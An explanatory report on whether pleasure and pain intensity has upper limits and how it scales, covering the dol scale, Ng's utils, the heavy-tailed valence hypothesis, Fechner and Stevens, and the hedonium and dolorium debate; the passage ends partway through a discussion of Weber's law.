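# How intense pleasure and pain can get: upper limits, scaling, and what deliberate optimization could add

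## What intensity is and why its limits matter

Pleasures and pains vary in intensity. A sprained wrist usually hurts less than a broken femur, and an evening of television usually brings less joy than the birth of a first child. Almost everyone agrees on rankings like these, but people disagree about whether the worst human pain is about ten times as intense as a mild one or a hundred thousand times. They also disagree about whether an animal or an engineered mind could feel something stronger than any human ever has.

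The subject draws on pain research, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Since 2012, a small literature has also developed on how much more pleasure or suffering a given amount of computing could produce if used to maximize either one, compared with what arises as a by-product of other activity.

### The parts of a hedonistic sum

The *valence* of an experience is how good or bad it feels to the one who has it. Pleasure and pain are broad terms in this literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) describes an inclusive usage in which pleasure includes all joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment, and pain includes all feeling bad, so grief and boredom count as pain along with toothache. Some experiences have no valence. Tying one's shoes, for example, can feel neither good nor bad.

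*Intensity* is how strongly good or bad an experience feels at a moment. In everyday speech, people sometimes also count duration, calling the pain of a broken leg strong because it lasts for weeks and the pleasure of a "like" on Facebook weak because it is gone at once. Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species*, part of a series on comparing the welfare of different animals, does not use intensity in that sense. When an experience stretches over time, its intensity is roughly the average of its intensities from moment to moment.

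An experience's *duration* is how long it lasts, and its *number of subjects* is how many beings have it. A hedonistic sum multiplies intensity, duration and number of subjects. One hour at level 6 contributes 6 units, as do two hours at level 3, or one hour at level 3 for each of two people. Pains count as negative, so half an hour at level −8 subtracts 4 units. This arithmetic works only if level 6 is twice as intense as level 3, not merely more intense, which is a large assumption.

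Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, named six dimensions of value in a pleasure or pain: intensity, duration, certainty, nearness, fecundity (its tendency to bring further pleasures) and purity. Several of these concern how likely a pleasure is, how soon it will come or what will follow from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* draws from his account the view that a pleasure's value in itself depends only on its intensity and duration.

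We can measure an experience's duration in calendar time or in subjective time. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write that a humanlike mind on fast hardware could think thousands, perhaps millions, of times faster than a person. If such a mind lives through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, they think we should count the thousand years.

Neither duration nor population has an obvious ceiling. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives, but adding more lives can reach the same total without any conceptual barrier. Increasing either duration or population, however, takes resources roughly in proportion to the amount added. A second mind needs about as much computing as the first. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that running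 one mind at double speed takes close to double the hardware, up to speeds well beyond human. Intensity may scale differently. Nobody has shown that a feeling twice as strong needs twice the computing, and if it needs much less, a designer would gain the most by increasing intensity.

### What intensity is not

The intensity of a feeling is distinct from the strength of whatever causes it. In a review quoted by Rethink Priorities, the pain researchers Hu and Iannetti observe that even in controlled laboratory conditions, the same mild stimulus can feel unpredictably intense to one person and be barely noticeable to another. Equally serious injuries also cause very different amounts of pain in different people. Temperature or electric current is therefore a poor measure of pain, and a law relating one stimulus to another does not by itself establish how the resulting feelings compare.

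Intensity also differs from arousal, which is how alert or stirred up someone is. Panic is both very unpleasant and highly aroused, but deep grief can leave a person slow and flat and still feel terrible. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) remarks that the bliss Buddhist meditators report in the jhanas, which are states of absorption, looks nothing like sensual pleasure or excitement. These reports are weak evidence of how strong the bliss is, but they show why a measure of excitement could miss it. Vividness is different from both intensity and arousal, since a ripe tomato can look more or less vividly red without the sight being pleasant or unpleasant.

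Intensity is also distinct from moral weight. Two people can agree that a pain and a pleasure are equally intense but disagree about their ethical importance. One might hold that they cancel out, and the other that the pain counts three times as much. As the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) describes the standard distinction, traditional hedonistic utilitarians give equal quantities of pleasure and pain equal weight, while weak negative utilitarians give pain more. Someone who builds that extra weight into the unit of intensity will report that pain can be far "stronger" than pleasure, and a listener may mistake this ethical judgment for a finding about minds.

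Some philosophers give weight to who has a feeling as well as to the feeling itself. Shelly Kagan, for example, holds that a being's interests should count for more if it has higher moral status. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a *super-patient*. They use a separate term, *super-beneficiary*, for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and only this second concept bears on intensity.

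A limit on moral value is likewise different from a limit on feeling. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on priorities for the long-term future, discusses theories on which the value of an outcome rises with total well-being but levels off below some maximum. Someone could accept such a theory and still think that pleasure has no upper limit. It is equally coherent to think that each mind has a maximum intensity of feeling, but that total value grows without limit as the number of minds increases.

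### Hedonic range, and welfare by design

A being's *hedonic range* is the span from the worst to the best experience it can have. Few people ever reach their own extremes, so the range they experience is usually narrower. Rethink Priorities distinguishes the range an individual experiences, the range that is common for its species, and the range that is possible for it. In an invented example, pigs and chickens are both capable of experiences from −100 to +100, but pigs ordinarily stay between −90 and +90 and chickens between −10 and +10. Someone who observed only ordinary life on farms would wrongly conclude that pigs' hedonic range is nine times as wide as chickens', when the two are equal.

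The range of pleasure and pain possible for an animal depends on which interventions one allows. Rethink Priorities excludes the case of a mad scientist who re-engineers an animal to feel as much pain as physics permits, because including it would make every animal's range too wide to be useful. That is sensible for comparing existing species. But the re-engineered animal is the interesting case when the question is what design could add, and it is cleaner to treat it as a new being with its own range.

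A designer could also make a mind feel better without extending the range of what it can feel. Human pleasures are intermittent because hunger regulates the enjoyment of food, libido regulates the enjoyment of sex, and boredom and tolerance weaken most repeated pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could do without these restraints and spend far more of their time near the top of the existing human scale. They also raise the separate, more speculative possibility that engineered minds could reach levels of bliss that no human brain can produce. Evidence for one of these possibilities is not evidence for the other.

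*Optimized welfare* is happiness or suffering that someone produces by design. *Incidental welfare* is happiness or suffering that arises as a by-product of processes run for other ends. Research on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale, draws a similar distinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering calls suffering "incidental" when an efficient way of reaching some goal causes much of it, although nobody is trying to cause any. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, includes factory farming and animal testing among its examples. Happiness can also be incidental, as when a worker happens to enjoy the job.

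Optimized suffering would come from a system that someone had built for suffering, and as far as anyone knows, no such system exists. Causing pleasure or pain on purpose is not enough to make it optimized. A torturer intends the pain, but has to work within whatever limits the victim's nervous system has, and that system evolved to keep the victim alive.

### Where the question came from

In his March 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman imagined extremely efficient computers that could run something like an animal's nervous system for far less energy than the animal uses. He used *hedonium* for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy or computation, and *dolorium* for matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible. He guessed that the two would be equally efficient. The EA Forum's entry *Hedonium* credits the word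 to this essay and notes a broader term, "utilitronium", which can mean matter optimized for whatever one considers valuable.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought hedonium to a wider audience and described how one might make it. Bostrom imagined an artificial intelligence whose only goal is pleasure. To use its resources efficiently, it would leave out every faculty that pleasure does not need, perhaps memory, perception, planning and language, and simulate little more than reward circuitry. It might model that circuitry coarsely, replace repeated calculations with a table of stored answers, or let many minds share most of their machinery. Each of these methods reduces the computation needed to produce a pleasure without making the pleasure more intense.

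Although the word hedonium suggests unimaginable ecstasy, Knutsson observes that hardware optimized by hedonistic standards would produce the largest sum of pleasure, which might come from a great many mild pleasures. He says it is an open question whether it is more efficient to concentrate pleasure in a few very intense experiences or to spread it over many mild ones. So the limits of intensity matter to hedonium only to the extent that concentrating pleasure takes few resources.

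Bostrom also suggested that, even if morality favoured converting the whole universe into hedonium, people might keep the Milky Way for themselves and lose only a tiny fraction of the possible good. The mathematician Olle Häggström objected in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) that the fraction is irrelevant, since the choice affects only what happens inside the Milky Way. Keeping it might mean 10^24 thriving beings there instead of 10^45 even happier ones. The figures are made up for the argument, and Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the galaxy. But the objection depends entirely on how much better hedonium would be. If it were only twice as good as a flourishing civilization of the same size, keeping the Milky Way would seem a modest indulgence.

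The other strand of the debate began with human experience. In 2019 Gómez-Emilsson, writing for the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, argued that human pleasures and pains already span several orders of magnitude and that familiar pain scales compress the difference logarithmically. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), a later paper from the institute and the University of Derby, extended this criticism to the scales researchers use to measure well-being. If a 0-to-10 scale is read at face value, the most intense experience can be at most ten times as intense as the mildest.

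### Three questions, and what hangs on them

This report covers three questions. Does intensity have an upper limit, in human brains or in any possible mind? How steeply does it rise between mild and extreme experiences? How much could deliberate design raise it per unit of computation?

The answers to these three questions together determine how far optimized welfare could outweigh incidental welfare. Suppose a civilization gives one thousandth of its computing to hedonium and the rest to ordinary work, some of which happens to involve pleasure. If the hedonium yields ten times as much pleasure per unit of computation, it adds about one per cent to the total, and anyone who cares about happiness has most reason to look at the ordinary work. If it yields a million times as much, it produces about a thousand times more pleasure than everything else combined. If intensity has a ceiling near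 the human extremes, the designer could improve on ordinary pleasure only by using less computation and by keeping the system at its peak all the time. The gain from a constant peak depends on how steeply intensity rises, and could be a factor of ten or a hundred thousand if the peak is that many times the ordinary level. Without a ceiling, the designer could go further, as long as intensity grew faster than the computation needed to produce it. The same reasoning applies to dolorium, so a small amount of deliberate cruelty might outweigh a large amount of neglect.

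The size of such gaps also matters to current arguments about priorities. In one essay, Forethought considers the claim that the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than almost all others. If that were true, a future would tend to be either superb or nearly worthless by comparison, and modest improvements would hardly matter. Forethought takes the claim seriously but finds the case for it inadequate.

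None of this assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, which many philosophers reject. Some hold that a life goes well when a person's desires are satisfied, others that friendship, knowledge or achievement are good whether or not they please anyone. Experience usually still matters on both views, because most people desire pleasure and want to avoid pain, and plausible lists of basic goods include pleasure or something close to it. Gómez-Emilsson adds that even people who give suffering only a little weight should change their priorities if the worst suffering turns out to be vastly worse than they had allowed for. This is reasonable, though how much they should change them depends on their view. Hedonists also disagree among themselves. John Stuart Mill held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so two pleasures could match in intensity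 and duration and still differ in worth. If he was right, a total based on intensity, duration and the number of subjects leaves something out even if hedonism is true.

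## Whether intensity can be measured in units

Saying that one pain is a thousand times as intense as another assumes that intensity can be measured on a ratio scale. An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, but diamond could be 500 without changing the order. On an *interval scale*, equal gaps between numbers represent equal differences, but the zero is a convention. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether they are measured in metres or inches.

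Calling one pain a thousand times as intense as another requires a ratio scale. Suppose someone ranks three pains 1, 2 and 3, using the numbers only to show their order. Squaring the numbers to get 1, 4 and 9, or taking their logarithms, preserves the ranking. But squaring changes the worst pain from three times the mildest to nine times, although the pains themselves are the same. It can also change which total is larger. Two hours at level 2 add up to 4, which is more than the 3 for one hour at level 3, but after squaring, the two hours add up to 8 and the single hour to 9. If intensity has only an order, there is no fact about which total is larger. If it has real ratios, squaring distorts them, and the problem is to find the right numbers.

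Doctors can often manage with an ordinal scale, because they mostly want to know whether a patient's pain is better or worse than yesterday. Economists who average wellbeing scores need a scale with at least equal gaps between points. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* cites a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute in which only 56 per cent of participants reported using a 0-to-10 scale linearly.

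The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven thought happiness could be measured at best on an ordinal scale. He could say that he was happier than he had been as a teenager, but not that he was twice as happy, because he thought happiness had neither equal intervals nor an absolute zero. In *Happiness Surveys* (1996), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng disputes both claims. He defines zero as the state of being neither happy nor unhappy. He also argues that people can say the gap in happiness between one situation and a second is many times the gap between the second and a third, and that they do not dismiss the question as meaningless. Ng is certain that he was between two and six times as happy in 1995 as in 1967. He attributes the imprecision to poor memory, and compares it to not knowing exactly how much more water he drank today than yesterday.

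Ng seems right that happiness has a natural zero, which would allow ratios if the gaps between levels can be compared. His argument that they can is weaker. Yesterday's water had a volume that a jug could have measured, but Veenhoven doubts that happiness has anything corresponding to volume, and confident answers do not settle whether it does. Ng has a good reply to anyone who objects only that judgments about gaps are vague. He also cannot tell whether he was happier in 1986 or 1987, and nobody concludes from such cases that happiness can't even be ranked.

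### Whether there is one thing to measure

The taste of ice cream, the feeling of being loved and the excitement of a detective story feel very different from one another, as do a headache, guilt and boredom. If such experiences have no single quality in common, a shared unit of intensity would make little sense, because there would be nothing for it to measure. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity objection.

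In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen considers three replies. The first is that pleasures are united by our desire for them. Moen thinks this is backwards, since we want pancakes because they taste good. The second reply, which he finds in Bentham, splits each experience into a neutral sensation and a separate quantity of pleasure or pain, which is added into a single total for everything we feel. But someone who jams a finger feels a pain in the finger, not a neutral sensation plus a general drop in mood. A person who eats chocolate while pinching a finger can also feel a mild pleasure and a mild pain at once, which is hard to explain if we feel only a single total.

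Moen defends the third reply, *dimensionalism*, which holds that pleasure and pain are opposite ends of one dimension along which experiences vary, much as sounds vary in loudness. He takes the comparison from Shelly Kagan. A symphony, falling rain and a chirping bird sound nothing alike, but we can still say which is loudest. Loudness is a way these sounds vary rather than an extra sound, and pleasantness similarly need not be an extra feeling.

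I̶f Moen is right, a toothache and a bereavement can be compared.

Sharing a dimension does not give pleasure and pain a unit of measurement. Moen argues that experiences on the dimension exist "in terms of more and less", but the same is true of hardness on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals without measuring how much harder one is than another.

### Counting noticeable steps

The oldest proposal for a unit is the *just noticeable difference*, the smallest change that a subject can detect. The economist Francis Edgeworth, who wanted a mathematics of pleasure, argued in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) that utility has two dimensions, intensity and time, and that the unit of each is the smallest perceivable increment. He assumed that all such increments are equal, calling this "a first principle incapable of proof", and compared it to the assumption in probability theory that cases we cannot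 tell apart are equally likely. He also admitted that atoms of pleasure are hard to distinguish, "more continuous than sand, more discrete than liquid".

Edgeworth had been more careful about what the counting establishes two years earlier, in *The Hedonical Calculus*. There he argued that if one pleasure lies *n* times as many noticeable steps above zero as another, we should seek it as much as we would seek the other enjoyed by *n* times as many people, or for *n* times as long. He conceded that it was "open to question" whether the first pleasure is literally *n* times as great. His rule is therefore a guide to choosing, and doesn't establish that the steps are equal as feelings.

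Ng turned the idea into a questionnaire. His unit, the *util*, is a just perceivable increment of happiness lasting for a just perceivable interval of time. He included the interval because a barely better house brings more happiness than a barely better cup of coffee by lasting for years. He also required that the subject feel better or worse, since someone can distinguish many shades of fence paint without caring which one is used. In his worked example, a person drinks a cup of coffee over 50 seconds, with an average enjoyment of two noticeable steps. If the shortest noticeable interval is half a second, the 50 seconds contain 100 intervals, and the coffee yields 2 × 100 = 200 utils.

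Ng gave the questionnaire to 41 graduate students in Beijing, after about an hour of explanation. They estimated that one serving of something they moderately liked to eat or drink gave them 413 utils on average, with a standard deviation of 514. Real differences in taste may account for some of that spread, but other answers are harder to explain. The students' average weekly utils from all sources of happiness add up to about 268,000, yet they estimated that a big improvement in one relationship would add 787,000 a week, nearly three times as much. A few extreme answers could produce averages like these. The students were also estimating utils from imagination, and nobody had measured any.

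### The dol scale

Hardy, Wolff and Goodell (1947), in *Studies on Pain*, measured the just noticeable steps in pain from heat on the skin. They took turns as subject and observer, focusing a 500-watt lamp for three seconds at a time on a patch of skin blackened with India ink. The subject felt a standard burst of heat, then three test bursts, and reported from memory whether each hurt more, less or the same. They counted a difference as just noticeable if the subject recognized it in two trials out of three.

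Hardy and colleagues found that heat began to hurt at about 220 millicalories per second per square centimetre. Near that threshold, subjects could feel a difference when the heat rose by 7 millicalories, but at 480 it had to rise by 200. The researchers counted 21 of these noticeable steps between the threshold and the strongest pain subjects could distinguish. Because subjects could tell single steps apart only under the best conditions, the researchers made two steps the unit and named it the *dol*. The scale runs from 0 to 10½ dols.

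If the scale is treated as a ratio scale, the strongest pain is 21 times as intense as the faintest step above threshold. That is far below the factor of one hundred in the heavy-tailed valence hypothesis, so the scale would be important evidence against that hypothesis if both of its endpoints were well established.

Hardy and colleagues assigned 0 to the threshold sensation, but in earlier work they had described it as a distinct, sharp stab, which is already some pain. On their scale, the top is 21 steps above the threshold and so appears 21 times as intense as the first step. If the threshold sensation is itself as strong as two steps, the true figures for the top and the first step are 23 and 3, and the ratio falls to less than 8.

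The top of the scale is even less certain. Hardy and colleagues placed the ceiling of 10½ dols at 680 millicalories because stronger heat seemed to cause no more pain. Three of five subjects felt a difference between 480 and 680 millicalories. One subject could not tell 680 from 1,100. The lamp was also destroying the skin at these intensities, with 500 to 700 millicalories raising blisters and about 1,000 killing the tissue. The researchers suggested that the strongest bursts might have disabled most of the pain endings near the surface. The ceiling may therefore apply only to a small patch of burnt skin, and it gives little reason to think that a kidney stone could hurt no more than 10½ dols.

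### Whether the steps are equal

Even a reliable count of 21 steps would give ratios only if each step added the same amount of pain. The corresponding assumption fails for loudness, because a just noticeable difference between two loud sounds is a larger change in sensation than one between two quiet sounds. *Studies on Pain* (Hardy, Wolff and Goodell, 1948) tested whether the same is true of pain. Each subject felt a standard pain of 8 dols, then pains of 1 to 8 dols in random order, and judged each as a fraction of the standard.

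The three researchers' average reports matched the dol scale exactly. The averages for seventy medical students, who tested one another, were mostly within one dol of it. Hardy and colleagues concluded that a noticeable step is the same size throughout the scale, and that a 4-dol pain is twice as intense as a 2-dol pain.

This is the best direct evidence for equal steps, but the researchers had spaced the eight test pains evenly in dols. A subject who could only rank the pains could have reproduced the dol scale by spreading the answers evenly between nothing and the standard, without perceiving any ratios. Three of the subjects had also built the scale, and the test stopped at 8 dols, below the region where a heavy tail would show.

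Some older ratings suggest there may be a problem at the intense end of the scale. Before the researchers had the dol, they rated heat pains from one to ten "plus", with ten for the worst pain they had ever experienced. They rated the most intense stimuli 11 and 12. They said they were stretching the scale because they had found they could feel more degrees of pain than they had imagined.

The dol scale fell out of favour without anyone showing that its steps were unequal. Nizami and Barnes (2022), in *Discrediting the "Discrediting" of Psychophysics*, trace its poor reputation to the anaesthesiologist Henry Beecher, who argued in the 1950s that we can learn little about a frightened patient's pain from a brief burn in a calm laboratory. Other laboratories also had difficulty reproducing the steady pain thresholds that Hardy's group reported. But Nizami and Barnes point out that Beecher criticised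 the use of those thresholds to test painkillers and largely did not challenge the scale of noticeable steps.

His complaint still matters for intensity as used here. Hardy and colleagues told their subjects to judge the sensation and ignore overall distress, which depends on how long the pain might last and what it might mean. But fear can make the experience itself feel worse.

### Judging ratios directly

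If people can judge ratios of pain, an experimenter can skip the steps and ask for the ratios. In *The validation of visual analogue scales as ratio scale measures*, Price, McGrath and colleagues (1983) pressed a heated device against the forearms of chronic pain patients and healthy volunteers for five seconds, at six temperatures from 43 to 51 degrees Celsius. The subjects marked one line to show how strong the sensation was and another to show how unpleasant it was.

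Both sets of marks followed power functions, in which the response is proportional to the stimulus raised to a fixed exponent. The exponent was 2.1 for sensation and 3.8 for unpleasantness. Doubling the stimulus value used in the function would multiply the sensation rating by about 4.3 and the unpleasantness rating by about 14. Unpleasantness rose much more steeply than sensation, which is a reason not to treat the dol scale as a measure of how bad pain feels. The functions also predicted the ratios subjects gave when Price and colleagues asked for them directly.

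That agreement shows that people use numbers consistently, but not that those numbers match the true ratios of intensity. Suppose that pain B is twice as intense as A, and C is three times as intense as B, so that C is six times as intense as A. A subject who unknowingly reports the square of every ratio will say 4, 9 and 36. These answers are as consistent as the true ones, because 4 × 9 = 36. The same holds for any other exponent. It also holds for a subject who perceives only differences in intensity, not ratios, and has learned to call each difference of a certain size "twice as bad". Checking such judgements against one another therefore cannot show which exponent is correct, and without the exponent we cannot tell whether the worst pain is ten or a thousand times as intense as a mild one.

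### Trading intensity for time

We can use people's choices instead of their numerical reports to compare intensities. If someone is indifferent between one hour of pain A and ten hours of pain B, we can infer that A is ten times as intense. The ratio comes from duration, which already has a ratio scale.

In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a survey that asks people how many reasonably pleasant days, rated 5 to 7 out of 10, they would turn into bland days, rated 2 or 3, in exchange for one more best day imaginable. Suppose someone answers ten, and the lower part of the scale is linear. Turning a day rated 6 into one rated 2.5 loses 3.5 units, so ten days make a loss of 35. If the best day replaces another bland one, it must be worth about 37.5 units, although the same person would have rated it 9 or 10.

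The inference assumes that a pain lasting twice as long is twice as bad, and people may not judge it that way. One of Ng's students said that if a period's ups and downs cancelled out but his happiness was rising, he would usually call the period happy. Ng regards this as an error of memory. Even if he is right, a person who judges this way will give trade-offs that reflect the order of events as well as their intensity. Impatience has a similar effect. If the later hours of B, the ten-hour pain, count for less because they are further off, so that all ten have the same weight as five immediate hours, then A is five times as intense as B, not ten.

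Health economists often ask how many years of life a person would give up to be free of a condition. The answer measures how much the person dislikes a long illness, and intensity is only one part of that. Someone might give up several years to escape chronic back pain that is moderate at any given moment, because it would end a career and strain a marriage. Questions about a single hour, with no consequences afterwards, measure intensity more directly but are more artificial.

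Ng suggests replacing time with risk. Let *x* be a good situation, *y* a slightly worse one and *z* a much worse one. A subject chooses between *y* for certain and a gamble that gives *x* with probability *a* and *z* otherwise. If the subject is indifferent when *a* is 0.99, then on the standard theory of rational choice the drop from *x* to *z* is 100 times the drop from *x* to *y*. This method avoids the problem of long illness but introduces attitudes to risk. Ng acknowledges that people appear to violate the theory in experiments, and attributes this to factors such as regret, the thrill of gambling and plain mistakes. Correcting for these factors would require knowing how large their effects are.

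Trade-offs could at least be used to check the other methods. Under Edgeworth's rule, one minute of a pain twenty steps above zero should trade for ten minutes of a pain two steps above zero. If step counts, ratio judgements and trade-offs gave similar results for the same pains, the agreement would be hard to explain by the faults of any one method.

### Knutsson's objection

Knutsson (2017) doubts that there is any quantity for the methods to measure. He was replying to Shulman's suggestion that optimized hardware could produce as many units of pleasure per joule as units of pain. Knutsson compares this to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. To answer, we would have to know how much fear counts as one unit of fear and how much pride counts as one unit of pride, and nobody knows this. He offers the comparison as an illustration and does not claim that the cases are exactly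 alike.

He thinks the main difficulty is whether pleasure and pain are quantities that one can add, subtract and count per joule, rather than how to build a better instrument. He considers just noticeable differences as a possible unit and finds that they become less clear the further one moves from ordinary human cases. We can picture an experiment on moderate human pain, but it is hard to say what a just noticeable difference in pain would be for a fish. For hardware that does not yet exist, we would have to stipulate what the hardware must do to produce one step, and the number of steps would depend on that choice.

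Even with a stipulation, counting noticeable differences might miss what we care about. Knutsson imagines a system optimized to produce as many noticeable differences as possible. We might look at how it works and feel that it had "cheated" by creating a great many steps without suffering especially severely. For example, it could be so sensitive to small changes that it distinguished a million levels between comfort and a mild ache.

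Moen's dimensionalism resolves part of this. If pleasure and pain are two directions on one dimension, they are more closely related than fear and pride, and comparing them makes sense. But Knutsson also asks what a unit is, which dimensionalism doesn't explain. He concludes that either the question about efficiency has no meaning, or its answer depends on which conception of pleasure and pain one adopts, and the convenient conception may not be the morally relevant one.

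### The integer experience test

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy address the related worry that a wide range of intensity is only an artefact of using a small unit, just as a table's length is a larger number in millimetres than in metres. They devised a thought experiment, the *integer experience test*, to show that their hypothesis concerns more than the choice of unit.

The test assumes that at least some experiences vary in how intense their pleasure or pain is for a given person, and that nobody has infinite sensitivity, so some changes are too small to notice. For example, an extra cent on a large lottery win would not add to the winner's joy. The participant begins in a neutral state, and the experimenter adds pain in tiny amounts. Each time the participant consciously reports a difference, the score goes up by one. The test ends when the participant loses consciousness or stops noticing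 any difference however much pain the experimenter adds. A separate run does the same for pleasure, and also stops if the added pleasure turns into discomfort that the experimenter cannot correct.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy hold that a person would score higher in a world where their hypothesis is true than in one where it is false. The difference would not depend on the choice of units, since the test compares the same person's experiences in the two worlds. They say no one could physically carry out the test, although Hardy, Wolff and Goodell did something close to it for heat on the skin and got a score of 21.

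The test answers the worry about rulers, because someone who can distinguish 2,000 levels of pain differs in a real way from someone who can distinguish 20. But it counts steps without showing that they are equal, so a high score could reflect either a wide range or a fine resolution. Suppose two people's worst pains are equally bad, but one person can distinguish 100 steps up to that pain and the other can distinguish 1,000, each a tenth of the size. The second person scores ten times as high with no greater capacity to suffer. Knutsson's cheating system would score higher than either person.

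*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* also gives another reason to doubt that the steps are equal. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy consider the objection that people become less sensitive at extremes, as they do with loud sounds. They reply that pain might keep getting worse by amounts too small for an overwhelmed person to detect. If so, a step near the top contains more pain than a step near the bottom, and the score understates the range. Pain might also keep growing after the participant stops noticing any change, in which case neither Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's test nor the dol scale locates a true maximum.

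Researchers can check whether a person's step counts, ratio judgements and choices agree. But agreement would be weak evidence in an engineered mind, because a designer could set how finely it discriminates, what ratios it reports and which trades it accepts without knowing how much it feels. Claiming that such a mind suffers a million times as intensely as a person would require an account of which physical processes make up suffering and what makes it more intense.

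## What it means to say that pain scales are logarithmic

On a logarithmic scale, each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. On a base-10 scale, for example, 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If pain ratings work this way and we know the factor, we can convert them into ratios of intensity. But people who call pain logarithmic can mean three different things, and only one implies that extreme pain is enormously worse than mild pain.

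The *stimulus claim* is that feeling grows as the logarithm of whatever causes it, such as heat on the skin. The *reporting claim* is that the number a person gives grows as the logarithm of the feeling, so each extra point multiplies the intensity by the same factor. The *resource claim* is that feeling grows as the logarithm of the resources used to produce it, such as energy or, in an engineered mind, computation.

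| Claim | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus claim | feeling = log(stimulus) | Raising the stimulus from 10 to 10,000 raises the feeling from 1 to 4 |
| Reporting claim | rating = log(feeling) | A rise in the rating from 1 to 4 means that the feeling rose from 10 to 10,000 |
| Resource claim | feeling = log(resources) | Spending 10,000 units instead of 10 raises the feeling from 1 to 4 |

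Under the stimulus and resource claims, a thousandfold increase in heat or energy makes the feeling only four times as intense, whereas under the reporting claim the feeling itself has increased a thousandfold.

The resource claim has its closest precedent in economics. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people's satisfaction with money grows as the logarithm of their wealth, so doubling a fortune adds the same satisfaction whether it is large or small. *Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory* (2014) notes that the psychologist Gustav Fechner's law of sensation, published a century later, has the same form. Fechner regarded Bernoulli's formula as a special case of his own. Neither formula is evidence about how much feeling a brain gets from its energy.

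### From the stimulus to the feeling

The nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Weber found that people notice a change in a weight only when the change reaches a fixed fraction of that weight. If the fraction is 5 per cent, someone can just tell 105 grams from 100, and 210 from 200. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, a meta-analysis, found that animals approximately follow Weber's law on average, but with wide variation. In a few studies, animals found larger magnitudes easier to tell apart.

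Heat pain does not follow the law closely. In the dol experiments, the smallest noticeable increase was about 3 per cent of the stimulus near the pain threshold and about 42 per cent at the strong end.

Weber's law tells us when someone will notice a heavier weight, but not how heavy it feels. Fechner bridged that gap in 1860 by treating every noticeable step as the same increase in sensation. As *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) sets out the reasoning, a small change in sensation, Δp, is then proportional to Δx/x, the change in the stimulus divided by the stimulus. Adding up these changes from the threshold x₀ gives

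p = k log(x/x₀),

where k is a constant. With a fraction of 5 per cent, doubling a stimulus takes about 14 noticeable steps wherever one starts. A stimulus 1,024 times the threshold is ten doublings above it, so it feels only ten times as intense as a stimulus at twice the threshold. For strong heat, where the noticeable fraction itself grows, Fechner's assumption would make the feeling level off even sooner.

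Some researchers have since tried to show that a logarithmic scale is the best way for a nervous system to represent quantities. *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* points out that their result is logarithmic only if a magnitude's frequency in the world is inversely proportional to its size.

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens rejected Fechner's law. He asked people to judge the strength of sensations directly and concluded, in *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (1958), that "equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios". If doubling a light makes it look 1.3 times as bright, doubling it again multiplies the brightness by 1.3 again. This gives a power law, F = kSⁿ, where F is the feeling and S the stimulus. For brightness, n is below 1, so the feeling grows more slowly than the stimulus. For electric shock through the fingers, Stevens reported an exponent of about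 3.5, so doubling the current would multiply the feeling by about 11 and quadrupling it by about 128.

That is the reverse of the stimulus claim, and the exponent of 3.8 that Price, McGrath and colleagues found for the unpleasantness of heat is also evidence against that claim. But the evidence for shock is mixed. *Magnitude scales for electrocutaneous stimulation* reports how 33 observers judged shocks over a nerve in the arm. A power function fitted their judgements no better than six alternatives, and the study found no adequate reason to reject a straight line.

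Another weakness of Stevens's method, which bears on every pain scale, is that it assumes people use numbers at face value. *Stevens versus Fechner* argues that they instead match the felt size of a number to the felt strength of a stimulus. Suppose Fechner was right about both, so that a number N feels as large as a·log N and a stimulus S feels as strong as b·log S. A subject who picks the number that feels as large as the stimulus feels strong will choose N = S^(b/a), which is a power law. Stevens's data are therefore consistent with Fechner being right. In that case the reported numbers grow exponentially with the feeling and exaggerate its range, whereas under the reporting claim they understate it.

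### Two readings of Weber's law

Gómez-Emilsson defends the reporting claim. His 2019 essay starts from Weber's law, for which he offers two explanations. The first is that the sense organs compress the stimulus and the brain faithfully renders the compressed signal, much as Fechner supposed. The second is that the senses pass on the strength of the stimulus fairly accurately, but we have difficulty comparing the resulting experiences. On this view, a pain of 1,010 units really is 10 units worse than a pain of 1,000, but nobody can tell, although anyone could tell a pain of 20 units from a pain of 10. He thinks the second explanation is much closer to the truth for pleasure and pain.

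The disagreement is old. *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* recounts that Fechner interpreted Weber's result as a law of perception, while Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of psychology, interpreted it as a law about how people judge the ratio between two sensations.

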